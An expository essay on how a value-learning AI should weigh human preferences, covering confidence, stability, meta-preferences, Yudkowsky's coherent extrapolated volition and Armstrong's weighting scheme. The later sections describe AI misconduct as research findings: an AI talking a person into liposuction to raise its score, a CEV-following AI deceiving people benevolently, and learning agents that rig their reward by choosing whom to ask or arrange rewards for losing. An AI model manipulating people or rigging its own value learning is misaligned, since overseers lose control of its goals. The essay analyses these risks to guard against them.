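The proposal gives a value learner reason to record meta-preferences as well as preferences. But given the golf case, the learner should not treat the strength of a meta-preference as confidence. It also needs to know why the manager wants to like golf.

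### What an improved self would want

Lenman's own reply adds a belief to the desire. On this account, to judge that I ought to do something is to want to do it because I think an improved version of me, perhaps better informed and cleverer, would want me to. My confidence is how sure I am of what that improved self would want, and importance is how strongly I think that self would want it. Lenman is quite sure that an improved Lenman would like him to give up smoking, but has no idea whether his improved self would think he should be married by now.

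How strongly the actual Lenman wants to give up is a further quantity. It shows how much he cares about doing what he thinks he ought to do, and when it falls short, he shows weakness of will. Nadia's late nights may be similar. She may be certain that an improved Nadia would very much want her to be asleep by eleven, yet want this only a little herself. A learner that records only her desires would then mistake weakness of will for a judgement that sleep is unimportant.

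Lenman also repairs the proposal about wanting to want, and in doing so he finds that importance has two parts: how much a person's improved self would care that he has a desire, and how strong it would want that desire to be. A man may think his improved self would care a great deal that he enjoy food and drink, because it would be awful to have no taste for bodily pleasure, but would want him to desire it only moderately. An assistant that recorded "pleasure: very important" and supplied as much as possible would have misunderstood him.

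*Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists* (Ridge, 2003) proposes a similar account in which people can disagree about what makes an adviser ideal. MacAskill and colleagues object that such accounts cover only doubts about a matter of fact, namely what the ideal adviser would want. Someone could be certain of that and still doubt whether the adviser's wishes decide what is right. Ridge foresaw the objection and replied that ordinary people understand being asked how sure they are that pleasure is good for its own sake, but might be baffled if asked how confident they are in their concept of goodness. This reply reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a utilitarian who begins to wonder whether happiness is all that matters seems to be asking an intelligible question.

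### Attitudes to blame, and bets

In *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, Sepielli (2012) argues that any non-cognitivist theory that might explain what moral words mean inside longer sentences, such as "if lying is wrong, I'll be surprised", can also answer Smith. Sepielli borrows an attitude called *being for* from Mark Schroeder. On this account, to think murder is wrong is to be for blaming people for murder. Bykvist and Olson (2012), in *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude*, explain that how strongly someone is for blaming represents their certainty, and how strongly they are for blaming people represents how wrong they think the act is. Someone highly certain that tax evasion is a minor wrong is strongly for blaming people weakly for it, while someone unsure whether eating factory-farmed chicken is a major wrong is weakly for blaming people strongly for it.

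Bykvist and Olson's most telling objection to Sepielli's account is about depression. Being for something is a motivating state, and listlessness weakens motivation of all kinds. The account therefore implies that a person who becomes listless and cares less about praising charity work has become less certain that charity work is right. But people can lose interest in being moral without losing confidence in their moral views. A learner that measured confidence by motivation would make the same mistake and discount Nadia's values whenever she was low.

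Ridge also once defended a motivational account, but later gave it up. On that theory, falling in love would make a person less confident about everything in ethics, because it strengthens some of her desires and so makes the desires behind her moral judgements weaker by comparison. *Quasi-realism and normative certitude* reports that critics have found several such replies to Smith inadequate, including Sepielli's.

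In *Normative certitude for expressivists*, Ridge (2018) replies that Smith was wrong to look for extra structure in the desire. Decision theorists usually understand confidence through the bets a person would make, in a broad sense of "bet". Someone who crosses at a red light, for example, is betting a good deal on the drivers stopping. These dispositions to bet belong to the person's whole outlook, not to any one judgement. Moral bets are stranger, but Ridge thinks they make sense. For someone who believes that liars suffer in the afterlife, telling a lie is a bet that lying isn't wrong. For other people, the stake could be their wish to do the right thing, whatever that is.

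Offering someone a bet can change the confidence it is meant to measure. Ridge is nearly certain that he won't bang his head against the wall in the next minute, but he would be much less certain if someone offered him money to do it. How a person bets on lying also depends on how sure she is that the payoff will follow, so measuring her confidence about lying requires knowing her confidence about the payoff. Ridge notes that these problems affect confidence of every kind, including confidence about the weather.

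If Ridge is right, a record of desires doesn't need a separate entry for confidence, but the learner needs more than one choice for each desire. From one evening's viewing, it can't tell a mild preference Nadia is sure of from a strong one she doubts. It has to see, or predict, what she would do as the stakes and payoffs vary. Brian Hill has built a model of how confidence and stakes combine.

### Doubt as being torn

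Makins looks for the missing feature in conflict between desires. In Plato's story, Leontius passes some corpses and longs both to look and to turn away. Psychologists used to measure attitudes on a single scale from favourable to unfavourable, which would put Leontius in the middle, with people who don't care. In 1972 K. J. Kaplan proposed measuring the positive and negative sides separately, and researchers found that people often score high on both. On Makins's account, a person is more ambivalent when her conflicting reasons are stronger and more closely balanced, and this ambivalence can play the role of low confidence.

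The main example of ambivalence is Sartre's student, who during the Second World War could join the Free French or stay with his mother, who had no other surviving child. Makins describes him as divided, because he knows that he wants to go and also that he wants to stay. This is different from being unsure about tomorrow's weather. Ambivalence also has the expected effect on behaviour. In studies of diet, smoking and drug use, the more ambivalent people were, the less well their attitudes predicted what they did.

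This seems right about the student, but a person can be torn without being unsure. The student might become certain that he must stay and still long to go. Someone who doubts that insects have rights, on the other hand, may feel no conflict. Makins replies to such cases that hardly anyone but a few philosophers assigns probabilities to moral theories. That is true, but people don't need a theory to be unsure whether insects have rights.

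A value learner should record how strongly a person wants a thing and how strongly they want to avoid it, not just the difference. Someone who wants a thing with strength 8 and wants to avoid it with strength 7 has a net desire of 1, as does someone who wants it with strength 1 and has nothing against it. A learner that stores only the net figure will treat them alike, although the first person might welcome a pause and the second would find it tiresome. Because both desires already count towards the total, the learner should not reduce either one further for conflicting with the other.

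### Acting now or finding out first

Suppose Nadia has a month's leave and can spend it on her novel or on a walking holiday. The holiday is certain to be worth 6. Writing would be worth 10 if she is right that it's worthwhile, and 0 if she is wrong. She is 70% confident that she is right, so the expected value of writing is 0.7 × 10 = 7, and she should write if she has to decide now.

Sepielli (2010), a dissertation on acting under moral uncertainty, gives a reason to multiply strength by confidence. It argues for choosing the action with the highest expected value rather than the one most likely to be right, because the latter approach ignores how serious a mistake would be. The plain product works here only because Nadia would lose nothing but the month if she were wrong. If being wrong meant that writing would make her miserable, say with a value of −5, the expected value of writing would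 be 7 − 1.5 = 5.5 and she should go walking.

Now suppose she can first talk at length with a friend who has written a novel. The conversation would move her confidence to either 95% or 45%, with equal chance.

| Confidence after the talk | Value of writing | Value of walking | Value of the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5 | 6 | 9.5 |
| 45% | 4.5 | 6 | 6 |

The average of 9.5 and 6 is 7.75, so talking first is worth up to 0.75 to her. But if her 70% is robust, so that nothing her friend could tell her would change it, she will write in any case and expect 7, and talking first gains her nothing. Robustness therefore affects whether she should talk to her friend first, but not whether she should write if she must decide now.

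A change in confidence matters only if it could change the choice. Writing beats walking whenever Nadia is more than 60% confident. If the talk could move her only to 78% or 62%, she would write either way, and the average value of 7.8 and 6.2 is still 7. *Moral Uncertainty*, by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, also discusses the value of moral enquiry, and the example suggests why that value varies so much. Enquiry is most valuable when a person is close to the point of switching and could easily move past it.

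Multiplying strength, confidence and stability undervalues the novel here. There is an even chance that Nadia would drop it after talking to her friend, so its stability is 0.5 and the rule gives it 10 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 3.5. That is less than the 4.5 it would be worth even if the talk went badly. The rule counts the same doubt twice, because the original 7 was the average of 9.5 and 4.5 and so already allowed for the chance that she would change her mind. A learner following the rule would also never recommend the talk, which is the best option if its drawbacks amount to less than 0.75.

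This assumes that Nadia's present confidence equals the average of the confidences she might reach. If she expected the talk to bring her down to 50% on average, she ought to be at 50% already. People are not always this consistent, and a learner may be able to predict changes that they don't expect. The newspaper reader is 90% sure today that a policy is right. Tomorrow she is equally likely to be 90% sure that it is right or 90% sure that it is wrong, so her average confidence in it will be 50%. A learner with no better evidence about the policy could reasonably use 50% for her. Her instability then shows that 90% was too high, and the learner should replace it with 50% without discounting further for instability.

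### Stability as authority

The argument so far treats Nadia as estimating how good writing would be. We can also understand stability as a measure of whether a preference should count at all in deciding what others do for her. Lewis defines a value, roughly, as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. On a view like this, a wish that would not survive those conditions has no authority, rather than being an unreliable estimate of something good. The learner should therefore give it no weight, however keen or confident the person is today.

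Stability then enters the weight as the chance that the preference is authoritative. If Nadia's wish to write would survive the talk with her friend half the time, it gets 10 × 0.5 = 5, and the holiday outweighs it. On this reading, the chance of survival replaces the 0.7. Lenman and the philosopher Simon Blackburn hold a related view of confidence. As Ridge describes it, they measure a person's confidence by how likely she thinks it is that a series of improvements would lead her to reject her judgement. Ridge objects that this is too intellectual, since people can be confident without thinking about how their judgements would fare. But if this view is right, confidence is already an estimate of stability, and multiplying the two still counts the same doubt twice.

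The gap between 7 and 5 arises largely because Nadia's reflection stops before her doubts are resolved. After a discouraging talk she would still be 45% confident, but the authority reading counts this as rejecting writing altogether. If she reflected until she had no doubts left, and her present confidence is well calibrated, she would end up in favour of writing 70% of the time, and both readings would give it 7. One conversation falls far short of Lewis's ideal conditions, so a defender of the authority reading should not treat a change of mind after it as final.

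A separate factor is sometimes justified. Suppose Nadia is 70% confident about writing on the assumption that the wish is her own, but the assistant has noticed that the wish appeared an hour after she watched an advertisement for a writing course. The assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that the wish is really hers, and that it should count for nothing if it isn't. The right weight is then 10 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 5.6, slightly less than the weight of the holiday. This doesn't count the same doubt twice, because Nadia's 70% did not allow for the advertisement. If she had already discounted for it, the extra factor would be a mistake, so the assistant has to know which doubts her number includes before it multiplies.

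The authority reading also assumes that people accept reflection as a judge of their wishes. Ridge mentions the Muggletonians, a religious sect that took the story of the tree of knowledge very seriously and regarded reason and knowledge as harmful. According to the philosopher Richard Holton, they would have seen their fully informed selves as Satan-like figures rather than ideal advisers. Lenman allows that more ordinary believers may also think there are facts they are better off not knowing. If full information would destroy such a believer's faith, she might see that as a reason to protect her faith from it. A learner that gave her faith less weight because it was unstable would be applying a standard she rejects.

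## Fred and the two boxes: coherent extrapolated volition

Believers who distrust reflection are a problem for any learner that lets an improved version of a person decide which of that person's wishes count. The learner could give people a say in how it improves them, and trust the improved version less the further it is from the real person. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed both measures as part of a goal for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The AI would work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act only where those wishes agree.

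Yudkowsky starts with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A and his *volition* is box B. Like Lonnie's request for milk, Fred's request rests on a mistake about means. A helper could tell him where the diamond is, open both boxes, hand him box B, secretly move the diamond into box A, or let him choose wrongly so that he learns to be more careful. Knowing Fred's volition does not settle which of these would be best.

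It is much harder to say what code Fred would want a superintelligence to run. He is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, so he would need years of study before he could answer. Different possible future Freds would write different programs, and today's Fred might not recognise himself in any of those people. But some of his present wishes bear on the question. For example, he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

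### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust an extrapolated wish.

*Spread* is how unpredictable the wish is. If the AI can predict only a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, your volition shows spread. The outcome may depend on physical chance, on facts the AI lacks, or on calculations it can't finish. Spread therefore combines the learner's uncertainty with real indeterminacy in what the person will want.

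*Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would not want a banana if you got one but would complain if you didn't. Fred would be muddled about the boxes if he refused to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refused to discuss what should happen if he was wrong, and was still indignant to find box A empty.

*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now, and how shaky the steps leading to it are. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained the wish. At a medium distance, the wish would seem obvious to them only after long education and argument. At a long distance, they would find the wish incomprehensible.

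A wish has less influence the more it has of any of the three. Distance measures how far a possible future wish is from the present person, so it can be small even when a present wish is unstable. Fred's request for box A is very unstable, since one fact would end it, but his volition for box B is only a short distance away. Unlike the multiplication rule, distance allows for wishes the person doesn't have yet.

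As with Nadia's novel, an AI that has already averaged over the possibilities should not discount again for spread. Spread still matters when the AI can wait, because tomorrow you will know whether you want the banana. Yudkowsky largely uses spread this way for humanity as a whole. Where the future depends on decisions people haven't made yet, he wants the AI to leave their options open.

### Fred and Steve

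In an example of Yudkowsky's, Fred decides to kill Steve, saying that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. An AI that can look inside Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and that the reasons he gives are rationalisations. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The celestial beings are a myth, but the AI predicts that his wish to be free of hatred will outlast his belief in them and grow stronger. When it models a Fred with less hatred, that Fred is horrified by the plan.

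Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve, and calls this a medium-distance extrapolation. He adds that he wouldn't kill Steve for Fred in any case, and is asking only whether doing so would count as helping Fred.

Modelling a less hateful Fred isn't enough to show that he doesn't really want to kill, because almost any desire fades once you remove the emotion behind it. If Fred loved his daughter less, he would be less keen to pay for her schooling, but he still really wants to pay. The hatred is different because Fred himself wants to lose it and thinks it a bad reason to kill. This meta-preference determines which change the AI should model, and the model then shows what follows from that change. In Yudkowsky's procedure, the AI therefore checks whether Fred wants a desire included in his volition before it works out what the volition recommends.

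This protects a Muggletonian less than one might hope. Yudkowsky points out that the AI can't begin by asking what Fred would count as wisdom if he were wiser, because that is circular, but it can ask what he would count as wisdom if he knew more. The procedure therefore starts by adding knowledge, and the Muggletonian the AI consults already has the knowledge that the real one considers harmful.

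Yudkowsky sets a stricter limit for human helpers. They should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people predict each other badly and are too inclined to interfere in each other's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a human helper should accept his decision. Yudkowsky thinks powerful machines need different precautions. He would not call it help if a genie warned Fred that his wish was deadly and then granted it because he insisted.

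### Ten per cent against sixty

Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI predicts what everyone would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. The last condition is there because people develop their values around other people, so predicting how each person would develop alone would be misleading.

The AI acts on these wishes to the extent that they cohere. Coherence rises as more people agree and falls as more people disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. It also rises when people back their wishes with stronger emotions or "more settled philosophy". A strong, unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity might therefore counter a minor, muddled one held by 60%.

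Yudkowsky gives no formula, but a simple one reproduces this result. Each person's wish counts for its strength times its clarity, where a clarity of 1 means no muddle. In a group of a hundred, sixty people with a strength of 2 and a clarity of 0.5 contribute 60 × 2 × 0.5 = 60. Ten opponents with a strength of 8 and a clarity of 1 contribute 10 × 8 × 1 = 80, so the opponents prevail.

The place of settled philosophy in the formula is less clear. If the learner multiplied it by emotion, calm people would have little influence however carefully they had thought. Yudkowsky's wording allows either emotion or settled philosophy to strengthen a wish, which suggests adding them. The learner could then give heavy weight to a calm, considered view, but also to a passion with little thought behind it.

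A later article, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives an attractive example of weighting by strength. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligent AI, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. But large groups can have strong preferences too. The article also describes a case in which 90% of people, even after reflection, would enjoy owning artificial people as slaves so much that their preferences outweighed those of a horrified minority. One suggested safeguard is to extrapolate the wishes of those who helped build the AI and let them accept or reject the result as a whole. If they reject it, the AI tries again without the parts of people's wishes that would disregard everyone else if given unchecked power. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down.

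Strength can also give a tiny group enormous bargaining power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a parliamentary model, in which competing views negotiate and can spend their limited influence on the decisions they care about most. In the original version, a randomly chosen participant becomes dictator if the negotiations fail. A note that Yudkowsky added to the Arbital article in 2023 credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting the danger. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Score heaven as 1, nothing as 0 and hell as −100. If the other 99% would each create heaven, an ordinary person can expect

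0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

from a random dictator. That is worse than nothing, so ordinary people would do better to hand over all the world's resources in return for a promise not to create hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough to reject the random dictator as a starting point. How much power a preference has therefore depends on what happens if people fail to agree, as well as on its weight.

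### Why "no" counts for more than "yes"

When people disagree, Yudkowsky's rules favour leaving things alone. It should be easier to counter coherence than to create it. It should take less agreement to keep humanity out of a narrow range of futures than to steer it into one. Distance, muddle and spread should weaken "do this" preferences faster than "don't do that" preferences.

In Yudkowsky's example, the AI predicts with 80% probability that our very distant future selves will greatly value cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive today could understand. He thinks this may not justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping them from destroying existing cheesecakes.

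To see how strong such an effect could be, suppose a wish starts with a force of 10, and each step of distance halves the force of a recommendation but weakens a warning by only a tenth. These rates are illustrative, since Yudkowsky gives none.

| Distance | Force of "do this" | Force of "don't do that" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Short | 5 | 9 |
| Medium | 2.5 | 8.1 |
| Long | 1.25 | 7.3 |

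At a long distance, the warning has almost six times the force of the recommendation. If spread and muddle together become too great, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wants the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

One good reason for this caution is that a mistaken "no" often does less harm than a mistaken "yes", because ruling out one narrow future leaves nearly all the others open, while steering into one closes them off. People also agree more readily about what to avoid. Almost everyone would object to being turned into paperclips, but they may never agree on pizza toppings, so the AI in Arbital's article prevents the first and doesn't interfere with the second. A "no" is also often easier to reverse. If the AI protects a cheesecake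 today, people can still eat it or throw it away tomorrow.

But waiting can do irreversible harm. Yudkowsky wants extrapolation to reveal ordinary practices that our descendants would consider crimes, and he suggests that caging chimpanzees might be one. A recommendation to build the chimpanzees somewhere to live and look after them would need much more agreement than a warning to stop caging them. An AI that acted only on the warning might leave the chimpanzees with nowhere to go.

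Suppose a treatment has benefits that today's people couldn't understand, and the AI is 80% sure that they would want it if they could. Compared with doing nothing, the treatment is worth 10 to them if the AI is right and −5 if it is wrong, so its expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7. The long-distance discounts from the table reduce the expected benefit from 8 to 1 and the expected harm from 1 to 0.73. The AI would still give the treatment, by a margin of 0.27, but would withhold it at one more step of distance.

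A defender's doubts about an estimate of 80% for such distant selves would be a reason to lower the estimate, but they also apply to the AI's warnings. Treating the two differently is justified only if one mistake would be worse than the other, and the learner would have to estimate how bad each would be in each case. For a machine that could remake the world, a mistaken "yes" may well be far worse. For Nadia's television, neither mistake would do much harm, and it isn't even clear which option is the "no". If the next episode starts automatically, the assistant intervenes by stopping it; otherwise, it intervenes by starting it. Under a rule that favoured inaction, the choice between her two wishes would therefore depend on the factory setting.

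Arbital's article doesn't treat doing nothing as neutral. Refusing to feed starving people because they disagree about toppings would not count as help. If two people want juice and a helper can bring only one kind, the helper should look for one they both like, or else one that one person likes and the other doesn't mind, tossing a coin if necessary to decide who gets their way. A comment on the article considers someone who becomes dictator of the world and wants to be fair. People would justifiably object whether the dictator shared out all resources equally or left everything as it is.

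### The rules Yudkowsky demoted

Yudkowsky called spread, muddle and distance ad hoc when he introduced them, and expected to replace them with more elegant principles. Later in the same essay, he wrote that he had confused two purposes. He meant CEV as an *initial dynamic*, a procedure for asking humanity what it wants done next, and the answer might be to replace CEV. He had also been describing a "Nice Place to Live", a set of arrangements that people might enjoy living under. He decided that the rules about coherence and influence belonged to the Nice Place to Live, and that the initial dynamic could include them only if they didn't make that dynamic too hard to replace.

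His reason resembles the objection about inaction. If every large change needs wide agreement, the programmers' first attempt is hard to change even when it is bad. He observed that people could hardly ever get rid of compromise if they had to compromise on how to do it. He therefore wanted a strong enough win to be able to rewrite the whole procedure.

Yudkowsky called his CEV essay obsolete but kept the proposal, although an old LessWrong wiki entry, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, states that he considered CEV itself obsolete almost as soon as he published it. The Arbital article, which Yudkowsky and others last updated in August 2023, defends CEV at length without using spread, muddle or distance. It describes CEV as what existing people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments, and knew and controlled themselves better. Where they would disagree,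 the AI should leave matters alone. If they would agree on nothing, not even on avoiding paperclips, the programmers have probably chosen a silly definition of volition.

The article also says that CEV is too difficult a goal for the first superintelligence, which should have a more limited task. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, last updated in May 2025 and published by MIRI, which also published his 2004 proposal, calls CEV unworkable on a first try because human values are too complicated to teach that way. *Aligned to whom?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, still describes CEV as "our own stab" at deciding whose values an AI should follow, but considers that question a distraction while nobody can reliably give an AI any particular goal.

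Other writers also look past people's present wishes but drop other parts of CEV. *Position* (2026) objects that an AI following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that an idealised humanity approved of benevolent deception. It proposes fixed requirements, such as honesty, that no extrapolated wish can override. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing has a single coherent endpoint to extrapolate.

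### Does more reflection bring agreement?

Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to bring people's wishes closer together. Some disagreements rest on mistakes of fact, which more knowledge would correct, and others on poor reasoning, which faster thinking would improve. People might want to lose the impulses that cause the rest. He added that hatreds tend to cancel out, since each side hates the other, while the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, reinforce each other.

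Armstrong argues in *CEV* (2014) that the more we extrapolate, the harder agreement becomes. He imagines a fundamentalist Christian, a utilitarian, a Marxist and a libertarian. We could predict little about their daily behaviour from their ideologies, since any of them might be polite or rude, generous or arrogant, but we could predict more about how they vote and which charities they support. Ideology would matter most if each had complete power to redesign the universe, and one person's paradise would probably be hell for the others. Armstrong fears that asking people who they wish they were brings out these grand ideals, which contact with reality and other people has never moderated. He suggests finding humanity's common wishes before extrapolating them.

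A reply to Armstrong's post suggests telling each modelled person what the AI expects to happen, and asking them about particular situations they would live through rather than abstract ideals. A Marxist who could foresee daily life in his utopia might not choose it. But another commenter doubts that people's values are as alike as their behaviour, since social pressure can make people act alike without making them want the same things.

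Armstrong's order works badly when people disagree only about facts. Suppose Fred wants box A and his sister wants box B, because each thinks the diamond is in the box they chose. If the AI combines their requests before correcting their beliefs, it finds no agreement, although both want the diamond. Combining their underlying goals first would avoid this, but the AI would then have to distinguish their ends from their means before it extrapolated anything.

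Whether moral disagreements would also disappear is still disputed. In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026), Habryka argues that most people, including dictators, would want a world full of flourishing beings if they were secure, wise and well informed, but allows that people may diverge radically as they reflect. Several replies object that some people enjoy cruelty for its own sake and might still endorse it on reflection. Nobody has observed anyone reflect under such conditions, so both sides must reason from how people behave now. The dispute also assumes that each person has one reflective endpoint, which Carlsmith's argument puts in doubt.

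Yudkowsky suggests extrapolating just far enough for people's medium-distance wishes to agree, without interfering with long-distance vetoes. If that fails, the AI could try one other order of evaluation, and if that fails too, it should conclude that humanity doesn't want anything coherent. The AI could end up choosing an amount of reflection because it produced agreement, when a little more might have shown that the agreement rested on a mistake. To limit this risk, Yudkowsky allows only a small search for a good enough answer, and would have a human judge check the result before the AI acts on it.

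## Bacon, slimness and liposuction: Armstrong's scheme of weights and endorsements

Armstrong feared that extrapolation would replace people's ordinary wishes with grand ideals. In 2018 he published his own scheme, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*. It combines one person's ordinary wishes, including contradictory ones, into a single reward function that scores each future the person might live through.

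Armstrong wants an adequate result and distrusts elegant ones. Hedonic utilitarianism, for example, is tidy because it counts only pleasure and pain, ignoring most of what people value. He calls a result adequate if it isn't disastrous by the person's current values, and if each strong value or meta-preference strongly influences it unless the person's other values point strongly the other way. This standard leaves room for the several arbitrary choices he makes.

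### Weights and endorsements

Armstrong's example is a person who likes bacon and wants to be slim. The AI considers statements the person might agree with, such as "I like eating bacon", and assigns each a weight and endorsements. The weight, w, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how far the person accepts the statement. An endorsement, θ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much approval or disapproval the statement expresses towards a reward or another statement. Given suitable normative assumptions, the AI can infer that both preferences are real, because the person sometimes eats bacon but is sad about gaining weight and sometimes takes steps in advance to avoid temptation.

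Some online copies of the post have lost their displayed equations, so the formulas here are reconstructions from its text. In the simplest version, the score of a reward R is

score(R) = w(v₁)θ(v₁, R) + w(v₂)θ(v₂, R) + …

and the AI maximises the sum of all the rewards, each multiplied by its score. Suppose "I like eating bacon" has a weight of 0.8 and fully endorses bacon, while "I want to keep slim" has a weight of 0.6 and fully endorses slimness. (These numbers are smaller than Armstrong's, but only the ratios matter.) If the person must either always indulge or never indulge, bacon wins by 0.8 to 0.6.

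If the person also has the preference "I'm not worried about my weight", with a weight of 0.9 and an endorsement of −1 for slimness, the score for slimness becomes 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, and the AI would try to make the person fatter. But someone who isn't worried about their weight doesn't necessarily want to gain any. Armstrong therefore raises any negative score to zero. He records a wish to be fat separately, as a positive endorsement of the opposite reward.

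A single weight per statement has to represent both importance and confidence, so, like a record of desires, it can't show which of two people would benefit from finding out more.

### Values that disown other values

The person might also say "I'd rather not care about bacon". Suppose this meta-preference has a weight of 0.5 and fully disowns "I like eating bacon", with an endorsement of −1. The obvious step is to subtract 0.5 from 0.8, which leaves 0.3. But meta-preferences can refer to each other in a loop, with no obvious place to start. If two statements endorse each other, raising one's weight raises the other's, which raises the first again, so the weights can grow without limit.

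Armstrong's solution is to put the statements in some order and adjust them one at a time. The first keeps its original weight. Each later statement v gets

adjusted weight of v = w(v) + the sum, over every earlier statement u, of θ(u, v) × adjusted weight of u

or zero if the result is negative. The AI does this for every possible order and averages the results. The three statements about bacon and slimness have six orders.

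| Order | Bacon | Slimness |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-preference before bacon (three orders) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Bacon before meta-preference (three orders) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.6 |

Slimness now wins.

Averaging also gives definite weights to statements that endorse or disown each other in a loop. If two statements of weight 0.5 fully endorse each other, each gets 0.5 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, so both end up at 0.75. If they fully disown each other, both end up at 0.25. A commenter on the post suggested instead arranging values in levels, with each level affecting only the weights of the one below, and adding more and more levels. That works for many cases, but the weights of two equal values that disown each other would alternate between 0.5 and 0 forever.

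Averaging has a drawback when there is no loop. Nothing in the bacon example refers back to the meta-preference, so there is no reason to adjust bacon first, but half of the orders do. A single meta-preference can therefore never remove more than half of another value's weight. Even if the wish not to care about bacon had a weight of 100, bacon would score 0 in three orders and 0.8 in the other three, for an average of 0.4. Similarly, if an addict wanted above all else to stop wanting a drug, the craving would still keep half its weight.

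Armstrong also lets people's values change how the AI combines those values. For example, someone might want philosophical consistency to count for more. Statements can endorse or disown whole methods of combining values, and the AI adds up the methods' results, weighting each in proportion to its method's score.

### Opinions the person doesn't have yet

Armstrong next replaces each present weight with an expected future weight, which brings in stability. For each future it considers, the AI averages a statement's weight over time, counting later days slightly less:

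future weight = ∫ γᵗ w(v, t) dt ÷ ∫ γᵗ dt

Here t is the number of days from now, and Armstrong suggests a γ of 0.999. At that rate, an opinion held about two years from now counts half as much as one held today. The AI then averages over the futures, weighting each by its probability.

Suppose the wish to be slim has a weight of 0.8 now, but the person will give up dieting after 100 days and the weight will then stay at 0.1. Its future weight is about 0.17. In a similar case Armstrong describes, the AI predicts that slimming will be unpleasant and that the person will soon learn to live with their foibles. A future weight, unlike a weight under the multiplication rule, can also be higher than the present one, and can be above zero for something the person has never thought about.

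The method can also catch mistakes about means. People often want to be slim because they expect it to make them healthier or happier. The AI can ask how they would react to becoming slim without those benefits, even if that could never happen. If they would be disappointed, the AI should assign the weight to their preference for health or happiness instead of slimness.

But the formula measures only stability over time unless the AI selects futures in which people reflect. A person may stop caring about slimness after careful thought or because months of dieting wore them down, and the formula treats both changes the same way. If Nadia is going to give up on early nights by March, her January wish for sleep loses most of its weight, although she might have preferred help keeping to it. Armstrong's formula can include futures in which the person meets philosophical thought experiments or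 changes in ways they want to change, as in CEV. He warns that giving these futures more weight increases the risk of losing key parts of what the person values.

Armstrong uses liposuction to show how the method handles new questions. Suppose costless liposuction would let the person eat bacon and stay slim. They have no opinion about it, so "I want to avoid liposuction" has a weight of zero. They will come to oppose it if the first description they hear begins "lazy people can cheat by...", and to favour it if that description begins "efficient people can optimise by...".

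Suppose the opposition has a weight of 0.9 after the first wording and 0 after the second. With the operation, the person gets bacon and slimness, worth 0.55 + 0.6 = 1.15, minus the expected weight of the opposition. Staying slim without bacon is worth 0.6. If the two wordings are equally likely, the opposition has an expected weight of 0.45, and the operation scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.60. If the first, "lazy" wording is twice as likely as the second, the expected weight is 0.6, and the operation scores lower, at 0.55 to 0.60. The decision therefore depends on how likely the person is to hear each wording from the people around them, even though neither contains new information about liposuction.

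The AI may also influence the person's opinion of the operation. An AI that describes the operation as efficient can be sure of scoring 1.15, so it has a reason to talk the person into it. Armstrong therefore counts only futures in which the person forms a relevant opinion without undue influence from the AI, whether or not those futures will actually happen. He calls the exact definition vitally important, but he left it open in 2018.

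### Learners that choose what they learn

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, had already described how an agent that follows its current values while learning its future ones has a motive to manipulate the learning. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out when this happens. Their main example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking would earn the child a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1.

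If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *riggable*, because the learner's actions change what it can expect to learn. If the parents agree but the child doesn't know which career they favor, asking either one reveals a fact that the child can't change, so Armstrong and colleagues call this process *uninfluenceable*.

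A process can also be unriggable but still open to influence. If each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other, the child faces even odds whichever parent it asks, but its choice of parent still affects the answer whenever they disagree. An agent can seriously manipulate a process without changing the odds. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to earn the reward when the other side wins instead. It still has an even chance of being rewarded for a White win, but it can now earn the reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

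Rigging can even make an agent choose something worse by every standard it might adopt. If the child loses one point by asking the mother, whichever career it ends up with, it will still ask her, because it would get 10 − 1 = 9 points that way and only 1 by asking the father.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents to move around a small grid containing both parents, some money and a stethoscope. They scored the agents by treating the mother's answer as correct. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the standard agent avoided them so that the question stayed open, and went for the money. It valued this outcome at 4.9, but the correct value was −0.1. When the parents' answers were independent, it asked the father because he was nearer. It expected 5.2 but averaged 2.45 by the correct measure, because the parents disagreed half the time. An agent that treated only the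 mother's answer as settling the question averaged 5.0.

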